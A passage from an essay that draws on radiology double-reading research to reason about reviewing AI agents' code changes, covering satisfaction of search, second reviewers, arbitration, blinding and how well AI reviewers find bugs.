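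Spadini and colleagues found no statistically significant sign that the comment made people overlook the other kind of bug, and concluded that existing comments are helpful reminders. But in both changes, people who saw the comment found the other kind of bug slightly less often. Across the two changes, 63% found it with the comment and 71% without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 29 percentage points to a gain of about 11, so the study could easily have missed a loss as large as the one in the forest experiment.

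It is also unclear whether this is satisfaction of search. The reviewers didn't find the first bug themselves, because someone else had already pointed it out. They still had a review to write, and the researchers had asked them to find as many defects as possible, so they had little reason to feel finished. Reading a comment also takes less effort than working out a bug. The experiment is therefore a poor test of early stopping or used-up attention. It is a better test of whether people start looking for more bugs of the same kind. A comment can suggest what to look for just as finding a bug can, and the comment clearly did so for null checks.

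A comment can also influence where a reviewer looks. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment and found that developers given AI-written reviews mostly kept to the places the AI had flagged.

Fregnan and colleagues let reviewers find both defects themselves. Of their 106 participants, 26 found both the wrong boundary and the missing `break`, 50 found only one, and 30 found neither. About 25 would have found both if the two finds were independent, so finding one defect appears not to have helped or hindered finding the other.

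But we would normally expect skilled or careful reviewers to find both defects and careless ones to find neither, which should have pushed the number who found both well above 25. Satisfaction of search may have cancelled this out, or skill may have mattered little for these two defects. We can't tell which from this experiment, because every participant's change contained both defects. Spadini and colleagues also checked whether finding one bug affected the chance of finding a second, and their null result has the same weakness.

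### Prediction: one obvious defect and one subtle one

Suppose an agent submits a pull request with a password written in plain text in one file and the faulty discount condition, `membershipLevel > 2`, in another. The radiology and laboratory results predict that reviewers will find the discount fault less often than they would if the password weren't there.

Code reviewers have an extra reason to stop looking after they find a serious fault. The password alone is enough to send the change back, so further findings won't change the verdict. Reviewers may also expect to see the code again. An awkward variable name doesn't settle the verdict, so finding one should make them less likely to miss other faults than finding the password would. There is a hint of this in radiology, where readers of X-rays from injured patients showed less satisfaction of search when both fractures were minor than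 when one was major.

On the other hand, finding a password left in the code could make a reviewer more suspicious, because an agent that made that mistake may well have made others. Radiologists have a similar reason to keep looking after they find one breast cancer, since 6 to 60% of breast cancers, depending on the study, occur in more than one place. They still miss second cancers, so knowing this evidently doesn't always prevent the error.

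To test the prediction, researchers could make four versions of each change: one clean, one with only the obvious defect, one with only the subtle defect, and one with both. Each reviewer would see just one version of any change and equal numbers of all four types. The subtle defect would then be just as likely to appear with the obvious one as without it, which avoids the problem with the forest scenes.

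The experiment would need about 390 reviews of each version to detect a fall from 50% to 40%, whereas Spadini and colleagues had about 40 people in each group. Forty reviewers who each read ten changes of each type would provide roughly enough reviews.

The main analysis should compare all reviews of the version with both defects to all reviews of the version with only the subtle one, regardless of which defect reviewers found first. This avoids the counting problem that Becker's correction addresses. The software should also record how long reviewers continue after reporting the obvious defect, excluding the time they spend writing the comment.

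If early stopping is the main cause, reviewers who continue for longer should show a smaller drop in how often they find the subtle defect when the other defect is present. The subtle defects that reviewers miss should also mostly be in files they hadn't yet read properly. If reviewers are looking for more defects of the same kind, the drop should be smaller when the two defects are alike. If reviewers find the subtle defect equally often with and without the other one, satisfaction of search doesn't carry over to code review, at least for defects like these.

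After the author removes the password, the reviewer's chance of finding the discount condition depends on how they check the fix. If they choose to view only the lines that changed since the last review, they have almost no chance, because the condition isn't in those lines. If they reread the whole diff, the obvious defect is gone, much as in the laboratory displays that were shown again without the first target.

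The lay participants' rates from the forest experiment can illustrate how much this might matter. If 100 changes each had an obvious and a subtle defect, reviewers would miss the subtle one in 52 of them on the first reading. All 52 would get through if reviewers then looked only at the fix for the obvious defect, but about 22 would if they reread everything and found 58% of the remaining defects. If 100 changes had only the subtle defect, reviewers would miss it in 42, and those changes would merge without a second reading. So an obvious defect could make a subtle one more or less likely to get through, depending on whether it leads to a full second review.

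The figure of 22 is optimistic because a defect that someone has missed once is probably harder than average to find, and the reviewer will remember having read the code and may skim it. Full rereading should find some of the missed defects, but fewer than it would if the reviewer had never seen the change. Researchers could check this by sending the changes back with the obvious defect fixed and randomly showing reviewers either the whole diff or only the new lines. If reviewers who see the whole diff find hardly any more of the subtle defects than those who see only the new lines, removing the first fault doesn't help in code review the way it did in the laboratory.

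## What a second human reader adds

A reviewer who has missed a defect once may well miss it again, so it seems sensible to have a second person look. Radiologists call this double reading, and European guidelines recommend it for breast screening. A second reader finds more problems, but fewer than one might expect, mainly because two people tend to miss the same things.

### Who reads second and who settles disagreements

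The second reader can see the first reader's opinion in non-blinded double reading, but not in blinded double reading. Some radiologists call non-blinded reading "independent", while others use that word for blinded reading. Here, "independent" has only its statistical meaning, which is that knowing one reader missed a fault doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too.

The second reader may be a peer or a specialist, and double reading needs a rule for when the two readers disagree. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) describes the main options. Under an either-flags rule, one reader's suspicion is enough to flag the case. In consensus reading, the two readers discuss the case until they agree. In arbitration, a third reader examines the disputed finding and decides. In pseudo-arbitration, the third reader casts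 the deciding vote without knowing what the others disagreed about.

The choice of rule matters a lot. Suppose each reader flags 70% of faulty cases and 10% of clean ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Faulty cases flagged | Clean cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 10% |
| Either of two readers flags | 91% | 19% |
| Both readers must flag | 49% | 1% |
| A third reader casts the deciding vote | 78% | 3% |

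The either-flags rule finds the most faults but nearly doubles the false alarms. With a deciding vote, the readers find more faults than a single reader and raise fewer false alarms. In a 1978 study that Geijer and Geijer include, researchers combined eight radiologists' separate readings of 100 chest X-rays in various ways. The deciding vote worked best, cutting errors by 37%.

A software project that requires two approvals starts with something like the either-flags rule, because one objection can hold up the merge. The process can turn into consensus reading when the reviewers and the author discuss the objection. The second reviewer is rarely blinded, since a pull request normally shows earlier comments and approvals.

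### Why two readers find less than the formula predicts

If each reader finds a share s of the faults and they miss faults independently, both will miss a share (1 − s)². Together they should therefore find:

1 − (1 − s)²

Two readers who each find 50% of faults should find 75% between them.

Real pairs of radiologists do worse than this. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) covers 106,093 Dutch mammograms, with disagreements settled by consensus. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 later ones. There, the second reader didn't see the first reader's result, and a mammogram counted as flagged if either reader flagged it. *Detection of lung cancer on the chest radiograph* (Quekel, 2001) reports how 14 people read chest X-rays from 100 cases, 30 of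 them with early lung cancer. The table also includes two smaller studies from Geijer and Geijer's review.

| Task | One reader found | Two readers found | Two independent readers would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch mammograms, 2003–2006 | 63.9% | 68.6% | 87% |
| Dutch mammograms, 2013–2015 | 71% | 81% | 92% |
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | 33% | 46% | 55% |
| Lung nodules on CT scans | 64% | 79% | 87% |
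| Breast MRI | 80% | 91% | 96% |

The most likely reason is that some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose any reader finds 90% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. One reader finds 50% of all faults. Two readers who never confer find 99% of the easy faults and 19% of the hard ones, which is only 59% overall. Most of the faults the second reader finds are easy ones that the first reader also found.

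Differences in skill between readers don't cause this shortfall. If all faults were equally hard to find and readers were paired at random, pairs would match the formula on average, no matter how much the readers' skill varied.

Some faults are impossible for anyone to see, but the two radiologists in the earlier Dutch study must also have both missed some cancers that other people could see. A cancer that appears a year after screening may not have been visible on the mammogram, but researchers still count it as a miss. The study's figures would fit the formula if 31% of the cancers were invisible and each radiologist found about 93% of the rest. However, two radiographers, the staff who take the images, also read every mammogram. At least one of the four readers flagged 76.9% of the cancers, so no more than about 23% can have been invisible.

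Consensus can also lower the gain if readers talk each other out of a correct flag. It made almost no difference in this case, since calling back every woman whom either radiologist flagged would have raised sensitivity only from 68.6% to 68.8%. The second radiologist could also see the first one's opinion, which may have made them agree more often, though the second radiologist tried not to look before deciding.

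Blinded readers also miss many of the same cancers. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports the separate decisions of two blinded readers in England. Among 6,856 women with cancer, both readers flagged 3,251, only one flagged 680, and neither flagged 2,925. If the readers had missed cancers independently, both would have missed only about 1,550. The total includes 2,504 cancers found only at the next screening, about three years later, and many of these were probably invisible the first time.

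In code review, an undocumented requirement is most like a cancer that doesn't show on the image. If nobody has written down that customers at level 2 should get a discount, a second reviewer with the same diff can't tell that a condition excluding them is wrong either. A defect that requires tracing a value through several files is visible in principle, but both reviewers may miss it for the same reason.

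### What the second reader added in 99,013 screenings

Coolen and colleagues' study gives the clearest evidence of what a blinded second reader adds, because the programme called back every woman whom either radiologist flagged. First readers flagged 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers flagged another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. Adding the second reader raised call-backs from 3.0% to 3.6% of women and detected cancers from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000.

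The second reader raised about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer found, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first reader. This is unsurprising, since the first reader had already flagged most of the obvious cancers.

A single reader could also find more cancers by lowering their criterion. Under the simple bell-curve model, a first reader who raised as many false alarms as the pair would have found about 74% of the cancers. The pair found 81%, so most of the gain seems to come from the second reader. On the chest X-rays, two readers raised sensitivity from 33% to 46%, but false alarms also rose from 8% to 13% of the cases without cancer. One reader with the lower criterion would have found about 44%, so the second reader seems to have added little beyond the effect of a lower criterion. If a second code reviewer mostly adds objections, a team should check whether it could get the same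 result by asking the first reviewer to object more readily.

The extra cancers in the Dutch study also tended to be less aggressive. Of the invasive ones, 59% had the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Finding these early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The extra faults a second code reviewer finds might also be mostly minor, so an experiment should record how serious each fault is.

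Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently without a colleague as a safety net. If knowing about the second reader makes the first one less careful, the study overestimates the gain from double reading. Reduced care seems at least as likely in code review, where someone may approve a change quickly because a more senior colleague will look at it next.

### What arbitration saves and what it loses

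The English screening programme uses arbitration to avoid most of the extra call-backs. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed records of 805,206 women from the trial that reversed the reading order. First readers wanted to call back 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to call back 6.19%. After arbitration, the programme called back 4.08%.

Only the second reader flagged 627 of the 7,055 cancers the programme detected. Double reading therefore found up to 10% more cancers than single reading would have, and it also called back fewer women. The gain is smaller if arbitrators dismissed some cancers that the first reader had flagged.

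Arbitrators can make this mistake because their main job is to discard flags. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) notes that an arbitrator can't increase sensitivity but can reduce false alarms. It recommends choosing arbitrators who have over two years' experience, read more than 5,000 films a year and help to assess the women called back. The guidance rests on expert opinion, but the last criterion makes sense because arbitrators need to learn which suspicious findings turned out to be cancer.

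Norwegian data suggest roughly how many cancers this step loses. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues followed 487,118 screened women in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022). Two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if either had any suspicion, they discussed whether to call the woman back. For 23% of the cancers that screening detected, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the mammogram.

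The radiologists dismissed 30,242 women after these discussions. Of these, 117 were diagnosed with cancer before the next screening, and another 277 at the next screening. Some of these cancers may have been unrelated to the original suspicion. Calling back all the dismissed women would have caught at most 394 more cancers but increased call-backs from about 20,000 to about 50,000.

That may be a reasonable tradeoff in breast screening. A false alarm usually does less harm in code review, so an arbitrator there should dismiss fewer objections, especially to risky changes. Where possible, they should settle the dispute by running the code, which is often quicker than debating what it would do.

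### Hiding the first verdict

Some evidence supports hiding the first reader's opinion from the second reader. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and non-blinded reading among 1,119,191 women in England. When the first reader had flagged a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also flagged her 69.8% of the time if blinded and 74.7% if not. When the first reader had passed her, the second reader flagged her 2.3% of the time in both conditions.

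So second readers seemed to be influenced when a colleague flagged a mammogram, but not when a colleague cleared it. This weakens the case for hiding approvals from code reviewers, which rests mainly on the worry that an approval makes the next person less vigilant. One explanation is that first readers clear about 95% of mammograms, so second readers already expect a clean verdict and learn little from it.

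The study was not a randomised trial of blinding. First readers also flagged fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though they read the scans first, so the screening centres probably differed in other ways. Cancer detection was about the same with and without blinding.

Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which sensitivity was 83% with blinded reading and 76% without it. One reader's flag was enough for a call-back in that study, so a second reader couldn't have changed the result by following a colleague's suspicion. If the first readers were equally good in both conditions, the blinded second readers must have caught more of the cancers that the first reader had passed. The English and Dutch results therefore differ on the question that matters most for code review, which is whether blinding helps a second reader catch what the first one missed.

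Blinding second reviewers to earlier comments is probably more useful than blinding them to earlier approvals. A second reviewer who starts from a colleague's comments may stick to the places those comments mention, as developers did with AI-written reviews in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. If second reviewers read the comments after writing their own, they would still get most of the benefit of reminders such as the one about null checks.

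### Specialists and the cost of reading everything twice

Outside screening, the case for routine double reading is weaker. Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies and found that the two readers had significant disagreements in 0.4% to 22% of cases. Rates were generally higher when the second reader was a specialist, though specialists did the second reading at both ends of that range. Neuroradiologists found significant errors in only 4 of 1,081 emergency head scans, and specialists at a children's hospital had major disagreements with 22% of the reports on cases referred to them.

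The rate of disagreement overstates how much a second reading benefits patients. In one study of abdominal scans after injuries, the second reader disagreed with 30% of reports, but this changed the care of only 2.3% of patients. Many studies also counted the specialist as right whenever the two readers disagreed. Final diagnoses, where available, do give the specialists some independent support. In those cases, the second reading was more accurate 90% of the time at the children's hospital and 84% of the time in a study of brain and spine scans.

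Geijer and Geijer's main objection to double reading is the time it takes. By one estimate, hospitals that double-read a third of their examinations spent 20 to 25% of all working hours on it. Geijer and Geijer suggest reserving double reading for high-risk types of examination, and they think sending images straight to a specialist may be more efficient than having two generalists read them.

Duijm and colleagues' results support the point about expertise. Sensitivity for individual radiologists ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%, and the best one found a larger share of cancers alone than the average pair did together. Two of the eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught.

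A reader with different training may also help, even without being a better reader. Adding the two radiographers to a single radiologist would have raised sensitivity from 63.9% to 75.2%, more than adding a second radiologist did. But they would also have generated about nine call-backs per extra cancer, compared with about four for a second radiologist under the either-flags rule. Part of the radiographers' contribution therefore came from their lower threshold for flagging, and part from there being two of them.

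The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) estimated sensitivity at 83% for double reading and 75% for single reading, based on three studies of older film mammograms. Even in screening, the guidelines panel was divided over the size of the benefit. Ten members called it small, nine called it moderate, and one abstained. The panel thought that less experienced readers gain more from a second opinion.

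Coolen and colleagues doubt that dropping the second reader would save much in the Netherlands, because radiologists account for less than 10% of the cost of a screening examination. Code review needs no mobile clinic or X-ray machine, so the reviewer's time is most of the cost, and expense is a stronger objection to routine double reading.

### One, two or four code reviewers

The best experiment on the number of reviewers predates pull requests. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, professional developers inspected parts of a commercial product they were building. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team, and one or two teams to each piece of code. Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers and as many as teams of four.

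Teams that inspected the same code found few of the same defects. We'd expect low overlap if each team found only a small share of the defects, so it doesn't show that their misses were independent. Two independent teams that each find 30% of all defects would have only 9% of all defects in common.

In this experiment, the structure of the inspection explained about 2% of the variation in how many defects reviewers found, while inputs such as the people and the code explained about half. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) summarises this line of work as showing that reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects were found.

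In early results, reviewers who met to confer dropped 31% of the defects they had recorded individually beforehand, some of which were presumably false alarms. But 33% of the true defects were found only in the meetings.

Another study, of 308 inspections by industrial engineers, suggests that two code reviewers may be less likely than two radiologists to miss the same things. Individuals found an average of 53% of the faults and two-person teams found 76%, close to the 78% that the formula predicts. This would make sense if the faults were about equally hard to find. The subtle defects that remain after an agent's code has passed its tests may vary much more in difficulty.

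Evidence from modern code review mostly concerns security. Di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016), in *A security perspective on code review*, compared security problems that reviewers of the Chromium browser caught with ones they missed. Reviews with more than two reviewers seemed to catch more of these problems. The researchers call this initial evidence, and part of the link may arise because reviewers who suspect a security problem ask more people to look.

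Reviewers seem to find some types of defect consistently harder to catch. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews that identified a security defect with 374 that missed one in the operating system Chromium OS, and found that the chance of catching a defect depended on its type. Reviewers were also more likely to catch one if they and the author had often reviewed each other's code, and less likely if the change touched many directories. A second reviewer with the same background will probably struggle with the same types of defect.

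General experience may not be enough to overcome this. In an experiment cited by di Biase and colleagues, 30 developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, which suggests that they differed partly in their threshold for reporting.

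Giving reviewers a specific task seems more promising. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard et al., 2022) found that asking developers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist didn't significantly improve detection further, even one tailored to the vulnerabilities in the change. A second reviewer, even one who isn't a specialist, might therefore add more by looking for one kind of fault than by repeating the general review. However, the experiment didn't test pairs of reviewers, and a reviewer who concentrates on security may overlook other faults.

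### Prediction: a different reviewer for the risky changes

A calculation shows why it makes sense to be selective about second reviews. Suppose 45 of 1,000 agent changes contain a fault, roughly the verified-fix rate, and each review takes ten minutes. Suppose also that one reviewer finds 50% of the faults and two find 59%, as in the earlier example of easy and hard faults.

| Use of reviewers' time | Hours | Faults caught | Hours per fault |
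|---|---|---|---|
| First review of all 1,000 changes | 167 | 22.5 | 7 |
| Second review of all 1,000 changes | 167 | 4 | 41 |
| Second review of the riskiest 100, which contain 20 of the faults | 17 | 1.8 | 9 |

The numbers are invented, but the order should hold quite widely. A team that merges some agent changes unread should usually have someone read those before it assigns second reviewers to the rest. After that, second reviews help most where faults are more common or more harmful.

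Radiology research predicts that a second reviewer will help most if they haven't seen the first verdict, have different expertise and work on risky changes, and least with defects that are hard for everyone to find. The prediction about hard defects has the strongest support, because every pair of radiologists in the comparison above performed worse than the formula predicted. The evidence is weakest for the benefit of hiding the first verdict.

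To test this, researchers could ask 20 general programmers and 20 security specialists to review the same 60 short changes alone. Twelve changes would contain a planted defect, half of them security defects. The researchers could then combine the results of every two reviewers, which gives 780 pairs in which neither reviewer influenced the other. They should compare pairs at the same false alarm rate, so that a pair doesn't look better just because it flags more changes.

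Most pairs should find fewer defects than the formula predicts, and most of the defects they miss should be ones that few reviewers found alone. A specialist paired with a generalist should find more than two generalists. If mixed pairs also find more than two specialists, having different expertise matters as well as having more of it. If two specialists do best on every kind of defect, the team should give the change to a specialist first, as Geijer and Geijer suggest for radiology.

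Another group of reviewers would read the same changes but see a first reviewer's verdict and comments. They should find fewer of the defects that the first reviewer missed, especially defects far from any comment. If they find just as many, hiding the first review isn't worth the trouble. If ordinary pairs match the formula even for subtle defects, code reviewers share fewer misses than radiologists do, and a second reviewer adds more than we would expect from the mammograms.

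## When one of the readers is an AI

A second human reviewer roughly doubles the work of a review, so many projects use an AI instead. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare agent and human pull requests, 41% of the agent pull requests had only AI agents as recorded reviewers. Radiologists have worked with computer readers since the early 2000s and have tested them far more thoroughly than software developers have tested AI reviewers.

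An AI can mark suspicious places for a person to look at while reading. It can also act as a second reader, giving its own verdict on each case and leaving a human to settle any disagreement. Or it can triage cases by scoring each one for risk to decide how many people should read it. These uses lead to different mistakes, so evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

### Faults that the computer doesn't mark

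The main worry about the software's marks is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist in a busy session who sees that the software has marked nothing on a mammogram, signs it off quickly and misses a small tumour.

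*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the experiments on this problem, including a 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Readers became much less accurate when the AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice misled doctors despite their training in the limits of AI. Sánchez considers this evidence weaker than the evidence that AI helps, because it comes from single studies or limited designs.

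Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, looked at whether the timing of the marks matters. Each of the two experiments had 20 participants with no medical training, who searched 1,000 mammograms in each condition. A tenth of the images contained a cancer, and the marks were often wrong:

| | Mark on the cancer | Mark somewhere else | No mark |
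|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images with a cancer | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 900 images without one | – | 225 | 675 |

In earlier experiments of this kind, correct marks helped people find cancers, but people missed many more cancers when the mark was in the wrong place or there was no mark. Kunar and colleagues attributed this to over-reliance on the computer.

Some of that reliance is reasonable. In the table, only 20 of the 695 unmarked images (2.9%) contain a cancer, compared with 10% of all images. A reader who knows this should want stronger evidence before reporting a cancer in an unmarked image. A reader with a d′ of 2 should raise c by about 0.66, according to the formula for the ideal criterion. So the marks create a low-prevalence search within the unmarked images, and better software makes the remaining faults rarer still. The team may still find more in total because the software catches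 more, but people will probably get worse at finding what it misses.

Participants missed fewer cancers overall when they searched each image before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. Making the marks optional was less useful, because participants asked for them in only 34% of trials.

Searching first doesn't fully solve the problem, however. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study in which people covered less of the image on their first search if they knew marks would follow. They may have relied on the software to catch what they missed, much as a first human reader might rely on the second.

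On GitHub, an AI reviewer often posts its comments before any human opens the pull request. If people read code the way Kunar's participants read mammograms, this is worse than showing the comments after a human has reviewed the code.

### What arbitrators did with the AI's flags

An AI second reader can't distract the first reader, who doesn't need to see its result. The difficulty comes later, when the two disagree. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. After they excluded some cases, such as women with implants, 45,602 remained.

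The researchers knew what the two original readers had decided about each woman, and compared this pair with a new one made up of the original first reader and an AI system from Google. Then 22 readers, working in twos, arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every proposed call-back. With more than three years of follow-up, the researchers could also see whether either pair had flagged cancers that doctors diagnosed only later.

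| Share flagged | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 352 cancers found at this screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| 136 interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| 235 cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| 44,879 women without cancer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

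Before arbitration, the human-AI pair had flagged 124 of the 371 cancers found later, compared with 51 for the two humans. Arbitration reduced these numbers to 31 and 21, cutting the human-AI pair's lead from 73 cancers to 10.

The arbitrators had good reasons to overrule many of the AI's flags. Experts had recorded the true location of 84 of the cancers that the AI flagged and the arbitrators dismissed. In 36 of these, the AI had marked the wrong place. In those cases, the arbitrators looked at the marked tissue and correctly judged it to be healthy. Calling the woman back might still have led to a diagnosis, but only if the follow-up tests happened to cover the right area.

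In the other 48 cases, the AI had correctly marked at least one cancer. In 20 of these, it had also marked other places, which may have made the correct mark less convincing. The arbitrators also often had earlier mammograms for comparison, and an area that hasn't changed for years looks less worrying.

Going by the published rates, about 97% of the flags the arbitrators dismissed were false alarms. They dismissed the human and AI pair's flags for about 3,900 women without cancer and 117 with cancer. Whether that is good enough depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary call-back.

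The arbitrators dismissed 75% of the later cancers that the human and AI pair flagged, and 59% of those that the two humans flagged. This might be because they distrusted the AI. But the AI probably flagged fainter signs, which arbitrators would dismiss more often whoever flagged them, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Using the AI halved the number of ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 53%. Arbitration is more demanding, so the increase offset some of the saved work. The arbitrators knew their decisions would not affect any patient, which may have changed how cautious they were.

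A German study had a more encouraging result. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues added an AI to the usual two readers for 15,356 women. The humans read without seeing the AI's result, and every case that any of the three flagged then went to a meeting for discussion. The screening programme found 115 cancers, including 10 that only the AI had flagged. The AI missed 13 that humans caught.

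Finding these ten extra cancers meant discussing 2,264 cases at the meeting instead of 1,403 and calling back 838 women instead of 689. The extra recalls included about 14 false alarms for each extra cancer.

The German data also suggest that a human and an AI miss different cancers more often than two humans do. The average reader found 76.5% of the 115 cancers and the AI found 88.7%. If their misses were independent, together they would find 97.3%, and they found 96.5%. Under the same assumption two humans would find 94.5%, but they found 91.3%. The differences are small, and all of these figures are too high because nobody could count cancers that all three readers missed.

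The kinds of cancer each reader misses matter as well as the number. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a slow-growing type. The 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, which are usually aggressive. These numbers are too small to show that the AI is worse at finding dangerous cancers.

### Letting the AI decide how many people read

The best evidence for AI in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, as Conti and colleagues describe, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Readers first looked at the images without the AI's marks and then with them.

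| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, according to Sánchez. So radiologists found more cancers with much less work, and without lowering specificity.

On the harder test, interval cancers, the rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that reading less didn't cause a large increase in interval cancers, but not that AI reduces them.

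Screening detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have caused symptoms before the next screening. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, so nobody knows yet whether finding them earlier saves lives.

MASAI also doesn't show how much of the gain came from triage and how much from the marks, because the AI group had both. And it doesn't support leaving low-risk cases to the AI, since a radiologist still read every mammogram. The equivalent for code would be one person reading the routine changes and two reading the risky ones. The trial didn't test anything like merging routine changes unread.

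Other studies point in the same direction but are less certain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined five non-randomised studies and found that screening with AI detected 22% more cancers. Three trials with stronger designs, including MASAI, gave an average of 13% more, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The accuracy of AI working alone varied so much between studies that Ciurescu and colleagues advise each screening programme to test a system on its own data before relying on it.

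### Developers who started from an AI review

Tufano and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for code. They had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of short Java and Python programs containing 48 planted issues. Most of the issues were structure or documentation problems, and the rest were bugs. Some developers started without a review, and some started with one by GPT-4. Others started with a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers presented as AI-written.

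| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

The GPT-4 reviews had already identified 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers added very little. If they had also found half of the issues that GPT-4 missed, they would have reached about 71%, though that is probably too much to expect because the remaining issues may have been harder than average. The developers commented on fewer lines than those who worked alone and mostly stayed close to what GPT-4 had pointed out.

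Developers given an AI review spent longer on the task on average, although the difference could be due to chance. They seem to have put much of their effort into checking the AI's comments. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, and they rated their confidence about as highly as developers without an AI review did.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the human has finished. That order worked better in Kunar's study, but neither study tested it on code. Tufano's experiment had 24 reviews in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from AI.

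GPT-4 is now very old, so its 42% is weak evidence about current AI reviewers. How people respond to an AI's comments may have changed less. If reviewers still search mainly where the AI has commented, a team will catch more faults as the AI improves, but the human will add little beyond checking the AI's comments.

In real projects, people often ignore AI suggestions. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers proposed and 56.5% of those that humans proposed. For suggestions about defects, the figures were 16.7% and 53.7%.

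The AI was not necessarily wrong in the 83% of cases where its suggestion wasn't adopted. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 rejected AI suggestions that someone had replied to, and found that the suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of them. In another 24%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the comment was still useful. But at least 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment, so nobody recorded whether the comment was right.

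In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared agent pull requests that had comments only from automated reviewers with those that had comments only from humans. Developers merged 45.2% of the first group and 68.4% of the second. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy automated comments, after finding that in 60% of the abandoned pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important problem. But they didn't check whether the comments on merged pull requests were any less noisy. Some pull requests may also have had only automated comments because maintainers didn't want the changes and ignored them.

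### How many bugs AI reviewers find now

AI reviewers have improved quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each contained a bug that humans had confirmed, though the AI wasn't told this. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the merge in about half of the pull requests, and it was found after the merge in the rest.

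The best AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier. At that rate of improvement, any score more than a few months old is likely to be too low for current AIs. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

Yang and colleagues report that humans and the best AI, Opus 5, would together catch 82.1% of the bugs, against 50% for humans alone. They chose about equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed, so the 50% reflects the design of the test and doesn't measure how good human reviewers are. More usefully, they report that Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and 79.6% of those they had caught, so bugs that are hard for people seem to be somewhat harder for the AI too.

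The 82.1% also rests on the assumption that the humans would still find everything they found without the AI. Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would if they saw the AI's comments first.

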